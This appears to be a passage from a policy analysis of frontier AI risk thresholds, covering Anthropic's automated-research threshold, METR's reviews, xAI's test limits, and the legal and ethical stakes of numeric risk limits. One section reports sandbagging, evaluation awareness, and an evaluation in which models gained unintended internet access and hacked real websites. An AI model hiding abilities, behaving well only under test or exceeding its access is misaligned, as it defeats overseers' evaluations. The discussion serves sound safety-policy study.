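Showing that a model has reached a threshold is therefore different from failing to rule it out, but a precautionary rule treats both results the same way. Such a rule is much harder to follow when the next step is to halt development, and Anthropic has since dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

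### The rewording of the automated-research threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI systems that do AI research themselves more often than any other threshold. Such systems could speed up AI progress so much that other dangers arrive before people have prepared for them. The company's own list of changes records the revisions in order.

| Version of the policy | What Anthropic changed |
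|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI systems that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split it into two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Revised how it would decide whether a model had reached the threshold, mostly to clarify it but with "some substantive changes" |
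| 3.4, July 2026 | Decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been |

Under the current version, 3.4, the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as progress at double the earlier rate.

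In Anthropic's example of the doubling, more computing power and better methods together make a company's AI training nine times as effective in a normal year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, making training 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective. This takes much more than doubling researchers' output, because their work is only one of the things that drive progress.

The company compares the current rate with two baselines: the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to further acceleration. So although the threshold specifies a doubling, applying it requires judgements about what is plausible,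 substantial and likely.

Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and its July change shows why. The earlier wording left room for argument about whether to compare progress with its past pace or with what would have happened without AI tools. The tools might keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed sharply, which is a large effect by the second comparison but no change by the first. People inside the company noticed the ambiguity only when they discussed particular cases.

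In May 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the danger it had in mind more closely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the new wording covers too little. He accepts that replacing scarce human experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help. He also expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a reason to disregard it. He thinks a company would probably also act on an obviously risky model that its rules had failed to catch.

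### A factor of 1.97

The automated-research threshold got its first serious test within weeks of the July revision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models up to 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company wrote that its leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold acceleration.

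METR then examined the private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the company's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

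The result of 1.97 is just under the limit of 2, but the measurement is far from exact. METR also made a wider assessment in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its central estimate as roughly double the earlier pace, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times that pace. In Anthropic's example, where a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, that interval would range from a 17-fold to a 729-fold improvement in a year.

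The result also depends on which data is used. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the company's recent internal models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who can't see the internal models may therefore reach a different answer than those who can.

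The result also depends on what caused the acceleration. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speedup in 2025, but believed its models had been a key factor in keeping progress fast since then. A reader could judge the automation condition unmet by stressing the cause of the 2025 speedup, or met by stressing the models' role since then.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, read the policy and the public findings and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also estimated that researchers would have to work perhaps ten times as fast to double overall progress, because experiments also require computing power and each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, though Anthropic staff had informally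 reported a speedup of about twelve times. A tester who looked for a doubling in researchers' productivity would have declared the threshold met far too early.

Direct tests of whether models could replace researchers have also been hard to interpret. On one measure from the August report, described by Mowshowitz, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. That lead looks large, but on Anthropic's overall capability index Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects the index understates the abilities of Model 2, which may be built for specialised internal work.

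On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, it declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true because the policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes.

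Companies have good reason to count expected progress, because measured progress lags behind the research that produced it and a company that waited for conclusive data would act too late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But if a prediction is enough to meet a threshold, the company is making a forecast rather than only measuring, and developers distrust that kind of forecast when it concerns risk.

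Outsiders can't fully check this forecast. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw that evidence were very unsure how to interpret it.

The declaration counts against the suspicion that Anthropic would keep rewording the threshold to avoid reaching it. The declaration's consequences are less clear. Anthropic must get a full outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model beyond the threshold and the company has removed important information from the public version. That rule refers to models, but Anthropic declared the threshold met because of a trend and denied that its newest released model had met it. The company said it was still evaluating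 the implications.

Earlier decisions about this threshold had been easier. Anthropic (2025) determined that Claude Opus 4 did not cross the version then in force. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 Risk Report, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it thought the report's own evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement partly on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports, after the model's release, that the model had automated a key field.

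As one would expect with any threshold, tests give clear results for models far below it and unclear results for models near it, the only models for which the threshold matters. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also found that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### xAI's exact percentages

xAI avoided most of these disputes over wording with its two limits on test scores, 1 in 20 for restricted questions and 1 in 2 for dishonest answers on MASK. Anyone with the questions and access to the model can run the tests and compare the results with the limits.

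The remaining uncertainty in such a test is sampling error. If a model answers 40 out of 1,000 restricted questions, the measured rate is 4%, but the true rate for such questions could be from about 3% to slightly over 5%. Asking 5,000 questions would narrow the range to between 3.5% and 4.5% if the measured rate stayed the same, and would cost far less than reducing the ambiguity of the wet-lab trial.

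But the test measures only those questions. Suppose one model answers 4% of them, including detailed instructions for making a virus more contagious, while another answers 6% but gives only material found in school textbooks. The first meets the limit and the second fails, although the second is much safer. A developer can also lower a model's score by training it to refuse questions like those on the test, without making the same information harder to extract by other means.

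The honesty limit is harder to justify. A model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and still meet it, but not in 51%. Some danger may increase around that point, but xAI has not described it. xAI gets a clear result, but what it tests may have little to do with the harm. Anthropic tries to test something much closer to the harm, and its results are often unclear.

### Models that recognise a test

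All these tests assume that a model behaves roughly the same way when nobody is testing it, and that assumption is getting weaker. Anthropic writes in its 2026 policy that it can't guarantee it will always meet its own standard for preventing sabotage, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company says one limitation of its analysis is that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes.

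The main worry with capability tests is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. A model can hide an ability, but it can't answer a hard question correctly without having the knowledge or making a lucky guess. Sandbagging therefore makes low scores less reassuring without making high scores less informative. Quick tests were most useful for showing that a weak model was safe, and sandbagging makes them less reliable for that purpose.

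Tests of a model's behaviour have the opposite weakness, because a model that recognises the test can behave well. This makes good results less informative, whether on an honesty benchmark such as MASK or in a test of whether a model will sabotage its developer.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic argues in the August report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments of whether its models have dangerous tendencies. He thinks it could undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned, because such a model would have the most reason to hide it. Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, because they reason poorly without writing their thoughts down. Mowshowitz finds this plausible for now, but notes that the evidence comes from tests, where a model with strong covert abilities might hide them. Anthropic acknowledges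 that it could be wrong about those abilities.

Testers can also be wrong about what a model can reach during a test, in which case the result means little. Mowshowitz recounts that in one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to carry out a large review of past tests.

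### Would a risk estimate be any clearer?

Any estimate of a model's risk has to start from the same tests that capability thresholds use. If a company can't tell how much its model helps a novice, it can't tell how much the model adds to the risk, and a model that hides its abilities will distort both estimates. Developers can fairly argue that a risk threshold would have every ambiguity of a capability threshold and more, such as the unknown number of attackers. SaferAI's workshop on cyberattacks supports this argument, because two groups of experts drew very different conclusions about risk from the same hypothetical test result.

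This reply is right about the size of the uncertainty, but an estimate can also show when an ambiguity doesn't matter. In the invented example from earlier sections, a company allows an added 1 in 10,000 chance of a mass-casualty attack each year. Suppose its tests show only that the model raises an attacker's chance of success by somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points. Under a capability threshold, staff could argue for months about whether that range counts as significant help. Under the risk threshold, the company needs safeguards that stop 90% of the added successes at the low end of the range and 99% at the high end. If its existing safeguards stop 99.5%, they meet the limit across the whole range, and the company doesn't need a more precise estimate.

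That answer still assumes 20 attempts a year. With 200, the 99.5% safeguards would not be enough at the high end. The calculation therefore replaces a dispute about what "significantly" means with one about the number of attempts. This may be an improvement, because people can look for evidence on how many attackers there are, whereas evidence can't settle the meaning of "significantly". A company could get part of the same benefit by defining the word in advance, for instance as a doubling of novices' success rate in a specified laboratory trial.

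### An experiment on the two rules

Researchers could directly test both sides' claims about consistency. They could give 20 independent teams the same test results, safeguard data and threat information for one model. Ten teams would use a capability threshold to decide whether to release the model, and the other ten would all use the same numeric risk threshold. The researchers would then compare how often teams using the same rule reached the same decision. If one group split nine to one, two teams picked at random from it would agree 80% of the time, compared with 44% for a group that split five to five.

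The useful files would be those for models near the threshold, such as Anthropic's biology results from before May 2025 or its research data from July 2026, because almost any rule gives consistent answers for a very weak model. The researchers could also alter one score slightly and see whether the decision changes. They would need to record the teams' reasons, since ten teams might all hold a model back because they were following a precautionary rule, without agreeing on anything about the model itself.

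Agreement alone would not show that a rule is good. A company that blocked every release, or approved every one, would be perfectly consistent. Researchers would also have to compare the decisions with what longer trials or real-world use later showed about each model. So far, there are several public cases of people disagreeing about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but none for a numeric risk threshold, because the 2025 audit found no company that had set one.

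## Does writing down a number create legal liability?

The suggestion that developers avoid risk thresholds for fear of lawsuits comes from outsiders, who infer it from how companies in other industries handle documents that could be used against them in court. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues more generally that companies tend not to put dangers in writing unless a law requires it, because a written record can lose them a lawsuit.

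Its evidence is a legal guide that FindLaw published in 2016 and *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a court case about the Ford Pinto. The guide warns companies about engineers who report a possible design fault to a supervisor by email, because an opposing lawyer may later show that email to a jury. Neither source involves an AI company or a published limit on acceptable deaths, so the claim about AI developers' motives is a guess.

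### How a threshold could end up in court

The invented company from earlier sections allows its model to add a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. Suppose attackers use the model in such an attack and the victims' families sue. During discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents, the families' lawyers obtain the company's threshold and the estimates behind it.

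These could help the families prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A company with a written limit for AI-assisted attacks would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen one. It might also argue that the attackers caused the deaths, not the model, but in US law, someone else's crime often doesn't excuse a defendant who should have guarded against exactly that crime.

The documents could also support punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. In California, a plaintiff must prove "oppression, fraud or malice" by clear and convincing evidence, as Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages* explains. For negligence and product cases, the California decision *Woolstrum v. Mailloux* quotes the rule that the defendant must have known of the "probable injurious consequences" of its conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them. The families'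 lawyer would say that the company knew people might die, decided what probability of deaths it would accept, and went ahead.

The company could reasonably answer that a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm is not "probable" in any ordinary sense, and that the document records an effort to keep harm improbable. That defense works only if the company stayed within its limit. If its own staff had estimated the risk at 1 in 100 and it released the model anyway, the limit would be very damaging evidence against it. A written limit therefore creates the most legal risk for a company that ignores it, which is arguably the right outcome.

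### What the Pinto jury saw

On 28 May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, was hit from behind by another car, and caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned but survived.

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the Court of Appeals of California set out the evidence in the light most favourable to the winning side, as appeal courts do after a jury verdict. Ford had put the fuel tank behind the rear axle for styling reasons, which left only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a crash. In tests at 21 miles per hour, tanks ruptured and leaked. A nylon bladder inside the tank would have cost between $5.25 and $8 per car, and a group of changes costing $15.30 would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour in a collision like Gray's.

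Ford's crash test results reached the executives who approved production. Harley Copp, who had run the tests, testified that top management knew about the danger and the fixes and went ahead to save money. In April 1971, managers also discussed a report on how much Ford would save by delaying even minimal fixes.

The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that amount.

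In 1973, after Gray's death, Ford compared $137 million in costs, at $11 per vehicle, with $49.5 million in benefits from preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. This calculation wasn't about the Pinto's rear-end fires, but most people who know the case know a different version, in which Ford calculated that paying for burned customers would be cheaper than an $11 repair. MacCoun repeats that version in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, writing that Ford relied on a benefit-cost analysis to reject an eleven-dollar alteration to each Pinto.

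The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo dealt with fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, and covered about 12.5 million cars and light trucks across the industry. Ford prepared it for federal safety regulators and used their value of $200,000 per death. The trial judge kept the memo from the jury.

So Ford lost without the jury seeing its most notorious document. The case against it rested on failed tests, a list of affordable fixes, and evidence that senior people knew about both. A developer that uses only capability thresholds could easily leave the same kind of record, such as an alarming evaluation, a proposal from engineers for a better filter, and a message about the launch date.

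Calculations can still hurt a company in court. The 1971 report on cost savings counted against Ford, and the appeal court criticised the company for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". A risk threshold doesn't include a price, but a company that justifies its threshold by the benefits of its model is making a similar trade-off.

### Mock jurors and risk analysis

The best evidence that jurors punish such balancing comes from the economist W. Kip Viscusi. His *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) starts from a 1999 verdict against General Motors over burns to people in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. A Los Angeles jury imposed $4.8 billion in punitive damages, then the largest in any personal injury case. Viscusi attributes the award partly to GM's explicit analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. The trial judge later reduced the award to about $1.1 billion.

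Viscusi asked almost 500 people who were eligible for jury service to judge an invented car accident. Each person read one of several versions, which differed in whether the car company had analysed the risk before deciding against a safety improvement and, if so, what kind of analysis it had done.

According to the abstract of the published article, even a sound benefit-cost analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. The abstract of an earlier discussion paper goes further, reporting that such analyses made punitive awards more frequent. Companies that followed government practice and placed a higher value on each life faced larger awards, because jurors seemed to use that value as a starting point.

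In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost, although the size of the award depended on how the analysis was presented at trial. In a second experiment, jurors received model instructions for setting economically efficient awards but were unwilling or unable to follow them.

Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* also reports that jurors made their largest errors with negligence rules in cases of low probability and large loss. This finding matters more for AI because an AI catastrophe fits that description. A sample of state judges made fewer errors and was less inclined to think that any risk at all is too much. In real cases, judges can correct jurors to some extent, as they did with Ford and GM.

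How far these results apply to AI is open to dispute. The volunteers judged a written scenario, while the Pinto jurors sat through months of testimony. The legal scholar Neil Vidmar sharply criticized a book that Viscusi co-wrote on the same line of research, accusing it of "Avoidance, Error and Overreaching" in the subtitle of *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*. In 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on this research because Exxon, which was fighting a punitive award at the time, had partly funded it.

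The companies in Viscusi's experiments had found a possible fix and decided it cost too much, while a risk threshold can force a company to add a safeguard it would rather skip. Jurors might treat a company more kindly if its threshold had made it do something expensive, but his experiments didn't test that or compare a numeric limit with a capability threshold. Someone could make that comparison fairly cheaply by describing one AI disaster to several groups of mock jurors and changing only the kind of policy the company had written.

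### Negligence law asks for the same calculation

Jurors may dislike weighing lives against costs, but negligence law has long required something close to it. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Lawyers call this the Hand formula:

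*B < P × L*

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the loss if the harm occurs. If the precaution would reduce the risk without eliminating it, the fair comparison is between its cost and the expected loss it would prevent.

Suppose the invented company stays exactly at its limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. If an attack would kill 1,000 people, and each death counts as a $10 million loss, the total loss is $10 billion and the expected loss is $1 million a year. A new filter that stops nine-tenths of the remaining attacks would reduce the expected loss by $900,000 a year. Under the formula, leaving the filter out is negligent if it costs $300,000 a year, but not if it costs $5 million.

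In the first case the company is negligent even though it has met its own risk threshold. A limit on total risk doesn't show whether a further precaution is worth the money. Many industries address this with a two-limit approach, and an AI company with a single cutoff would benefit from copying it if it wants its threshold to help in court.

The example also shows why refusing to estimate the risk offers little protection: a plaintiff's expert can estimate P afterwards. If the expert persuades the jury that the true chance was 1 in 1,000, the same filter would have prevented $9 million of expected loss a year, and the company should have bought it even at $5 million. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have known, so a developer that never investigated the risk can still be negligent. It may have a better chance of avoiding punitive damages, since those depend more on what it actually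 knew. Lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer not estimating the risk, though a narrower one than people often assume.

### Capability thresholds also record what a company foresaw

Frontier safety frameworks already contain most of what a plaintiff would want to prove a developer knew. OpenAI's covers biological weapons and thousands of deaths, and one aim in the introduction to Anthropic's policy is to make sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". A developer with documents like these could not tell a jury that it had never imagined an AI-assisted attack.

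A risk threshold would add one fact, the probability of harm that the company considered acceptable, and this is the fact a lawyer would most want to quote in court. But OpenAI already estimates the probability of severe harm, and if those estimates are written down, lawyers could ask for them even if the company never adopted a limit. The liability argument therefore better explains why a company would avoid numbers altogether than why it would calculate them and decline to say which would be too high.

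The size of the disaster also matters, because once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, a bad document can't make the financial penalty any worse. At $10 million per death, damages would be $10 billion for 1,000 deaths and $1 trillion for an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether frontier AI companies would be unable to pay ("judgment-proof") if courts held them liable for about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. Companies should therefore be most afraid of writing down a number for disasters that would bring huge lawsuits but wouldn't bankrupt them.

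### State laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

A developer that broke its safety framework faced mainly bad publicity until California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The definition sets numeric thresholds for severity but not for probability.

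Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework and comply with it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if such a developer breaks its own framework or makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended act largely follows California's definition and its duty to comply with a published framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, note that California's law has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

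Both laws let developers decide most of what goes into their frameworks, so the laws penalise a developer for breaking a promise it could have worded more loosely. The table compares three promises of the kind that developers have made or researchers have suggested.

| Promise in the framework | What the state would need to show a breach |
|---|---|
| "The model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions" | A test result above 5% |
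| "The model will add less than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack" | A credible risk estimate above the limit, perhaps the company's own |
| "Our safeguards will sufficiently minimise the risk" | Evidence that no sensible person could have called the safeguards sufficient |

The first promise creates the most legal exposure, even though it doesn't limit the probability of harm. The laws therefore discourage any wording that outsiders can check, whether or not it contains a number. A risk threshold might even be fairly safe legally, because the state would struggle to prove what the risk was. The company could reduce its exposure further by not producing estimates that might exceed its limit, but that would defeat the purpose of having the limit.

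California law is also more lenient about estimates than about promises. A false statement about risk, even a badly wrong estimate, is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exception for a developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that misses its own target has broken the law even if it was careful.

Loose wording gave OpenAI a defence in an early dispute over SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and described the relevant wording as ambiguous. It could not have used that defence if the framework had contained a precise trigger.

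We can't tell from the wording of Anthropic's rewritten policy, first published eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, whether liability was the motive. Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", which is wording a cautious lawyer might want. But the wording also fits Anthropic's own explanation, which is competition, and the company had been loosening its rules since 2024, before the law existed.

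The threat is limited. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the full rules cover, and private citizens can't sue under SB 53. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A larger worry is that a victim's lawyer would use a proven violation as evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

### Proposals in Congress

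Congress had not settled the question by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) described three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. None was law, and none would override stronger state rules. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

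How a liability rule affects risk thresholds depends on whether victims still have to prove negligence. The law professor Gabriel Weil favours strict liability for frontier AI, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development with blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. If victims didn't have to prove negligence, a document showing that the company foresaw the harm would no longer help them win compensation, although it could still support punitive damages. The company would also have more reason to estimate the risk accurately, because it would expect to pay for every disaster it caused, whether or not it had been negligent.

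### Protecting companies that write a number down

If a regulator set the limit, a company's documents would record compliance with a public rule instead of the company's own decision about how many deaths are acceptable. People don't treat an aircraft maker's compliance with the Federal Aviation Administration's failure limit as an admission of guilt. Campos and colleagues want regulators to eventually set the limit for AI.

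In the meantime, their proposal would leave developers quite exposed to liability. They want a company to justify any significant departure from other industries' standards, for instance through a detailed cost-benefit analysis. Viscusi's jurors punished companies for a similar analysis. An official limit would not protect a company completely either, because US courts usually treat compliance with regulations as a minimum. The Pinto broke no federal rule on fuel leaks in rear-end crashes, because the rule it failed in testing had only been proposed.

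A safe harbour, a legal provision that shields a company from some claims if it meets set conditions, would go further. In one design, developers could volunteer to have private bodies check whether they meet a heightened standard of care, and those that passed would gain protection from lawsuits over misuse by their users. That is a large concession in return for certification. A narrower version would stop plaintiffs from using the existence of a risk threshold to prove malice, but would let them use all other evidence, including evidence that the company had exceeded the threshold.

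US law already makes similar bargains. Courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove negligence by citing repairs that a company made after an accident, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Federal law also bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in damages suits. Both rules protect a particular record or action that the public wants more of, while still allowing victims to sue.

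Any such safe harbour could reward companies for low estimates. Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Participants generally agreed that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a risk threshold. A sensible safe harbour would therefore lapse if a company had withheld evidence or kept its estimate low without good reason. Courts would then have to decide what counts as an honest estimate, which risk modellers also find difficult.

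Confidential filing seems simpler, but it wouldn't necessarily keep a company's risk assessments out of court. In California, large developers already send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, but a victim's lawyer could still demand the company's own copy. To remove developers' fear of that, a legislature would have to make the filings privileged, and victims would lose evidence that might show recklessness. Confidentiality also conflicts with the view of most participants in the study by Schuett and colleagues, who said a company should publicly disclose when it breaches a threshold.

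*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* takes almost the opposite approach and proposes requiring every developer to document its risks and open the documents to scrutiny. Courts could then compare a defendant's records with its competitors'. A company with a numeric limit would look better than one that had written nothing, whereas today it may only look more aware of the danger. The proposal doesn't include a risk threshold, but a legislature could add one to the list of required documents. Lawyers could then no longer advise a company to leave the figure out, though they would probably advise setting it as high as the regulator would accept.

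## Who decides how many deaths are acceptable?

Even if lawmakers protected companies from lawsuits over their risk thresholds, somebody would still have to choose how much risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum wants a multilateral discussion before that happens. Better data wouldn't settle who should choose, because a company could know the exact chance that its model will contribute to an epidemic and still have no right to decide for everyone else that the chance is small enough.

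### What a company would have to settle

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI model speeds up drug research and saves 2,000 lives a year. It also adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that kills a million people, which comes to 1,000 expected deaths a year. By a simple count, releasing the model saves a net 1,000 lives a year.

Many people would reject that count. The patients who benefit and the people who die in the epidemic would mostly be different people, and the victims never agreed to take the risk. Some would also say that a million deaths at once are worse than a million separate deaths, because a disaster on that scale could cause hospitals and governments to collapse. Anyone who gave the epidemic deaths three times the weight of other deaths would oppose the release.

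The choice gets harder if the company considers future people. Suppose the model also adds a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, that means another 800 expected deaths a year, and the model would still be expected to prevent slightly more deaths than it causes. If the company also counts everyone who would otherwise have been born later, the loss could be thousands of times larger, and no drug would make up for it. Philosophers disagree about whether to count those people, and a company's board has no special right to decide.

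The company also wouldn't know that the chance of an epidemic was 1 in 1,000. If its experts put the chance anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, expected deaths would range from 10 to 10,000 a year. Patients would die if the company held back a safe model, and far more people could die if it released a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues describe this as a choice of how to balance two kinds of error, and think the margin of safety should be larger when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse.

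A private company is badly placed to make any of these choices. Its shareholders and customers gain from a release, while the people at risk live all over the world and can't vote out its board. The company also profits from a lenient limit, so it has a conflict of interest in setting one.

### Does a company that releases a model choose a limit anyway?

Koessler and colleagues agree that these judgements are "thorny". But, like SaferAI's researchers, they point out that companies already make them implicitly whenever they develop or release a model. They see the difficulty as a reason to start early, to leave time for a proper discussion. They would prefer regulators to set the limits, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, but think companies should set them if regulators don't.

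This reply depends on how similar accepting a level of risk without stating it is to stating it openly. Suppose two companies release identical models with identical safeguards, and each model adds a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack. One company has published a limit of 1 in 1,000, while the other has written only that its safeguards "sufficiently minimise" the risk. The expected deaths are the same, so anyone who judges purely by outcomes should judge the two releases alike.

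The companies have made different decisions, though. The first chose a level of risk, while the second chose to release a model and may not know whether it accepted a risk of 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20. "Implicit decision" is a generous term for this, because the second company may never have weighed the deaths against the benefits. But people exposed to the risk have no reason to prefer a company that never assessed it to one that did.

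A company that states a numeric risk limit is more exposed politically. If its limit is 1 in 1,000 and new evidence puts the risk at 1 in 200, critics can show that it has exceeded its own limit. They can also argue that 1 in 1,000 was too lenient from the start. If a company has stated no limit, critics have no number to dispute, and the company can say that its safeguards still seem sufficient.

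However, publishing a number could influence other companies and regulators in a way that a quiet release doesn't. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. If a leading AI company published a limit of 1 in 1,000, its competitors might adopt it, and a regulator might later use it as a starting point. The company would then have shaped public policy well beyond its own products, which is perhaps the best reason to hesitate to publish one. It could reduce the problem by calling its figure provisional, publishing the reasoning, and asking a public body to replace it.

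If a company has no mandate to decide how much risk strangers should bear, it's also hard to see why it may release a model that exposes them to risk. Capability thresholds don't solve this problem. The Future of Life Institute found in late 2025 that Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks did not explain how the companies had chosen their thresholds, so the public had no more say in those than it would have in a numeric limit.

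Some people would object even to a carefully chosen number, because they think nobody should expose others to a serious risk without their consent. Regulators sometimes use consent as a test of whether a risk is acceptable. But no one can ask 8 billion people, so in practice this view also leaves the decision to governments.

A figure that Anthropic proposed drew criticism in October 2026. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the company's draft bill for Congress would let the government block a model that risked more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts.

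The draft did not say that 49 deaths would be acceptable, and California's SB 53 already used almost the same figures to define a catastrophe. Critics still read the number as a statement about how many people a company may kill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates also thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

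### How nuclear regulators chose their limits

Regulators in older industries had to make similar judgements and still set numeric limits. Koessler and colleagues identify three main methods for doing so: comparing with the risks people already accept in everyday life, copying another industry's limits, and weighing costs against benefits.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive used the first method in a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, which reviewed the risks people accept from activities such as driving. Britain's nuclear regulator now uses the two limits given earlier, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant per year. Risks between those limits must be kept "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule that goes back to a 1974 British workplace safety law. It requires every safeguard whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

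This demands more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would. In the previous section, an invented company considered a filter that would prevent $900,000 of expected loss a year. Under the negligence formula, the company could leave the filter out if it cost $1 million. Under the "reasonably practicable" rule, it would probably have to buy it, because $1 million isn't grossly out of proportion to $900,000. The answer is less obvious at $5 million, and critics complain that the rule is vague, leads to excessive caution and holds back innovation. The rule also still requires putting a value on lives, since the $900,000 came from counting each death as a $10 million loss.

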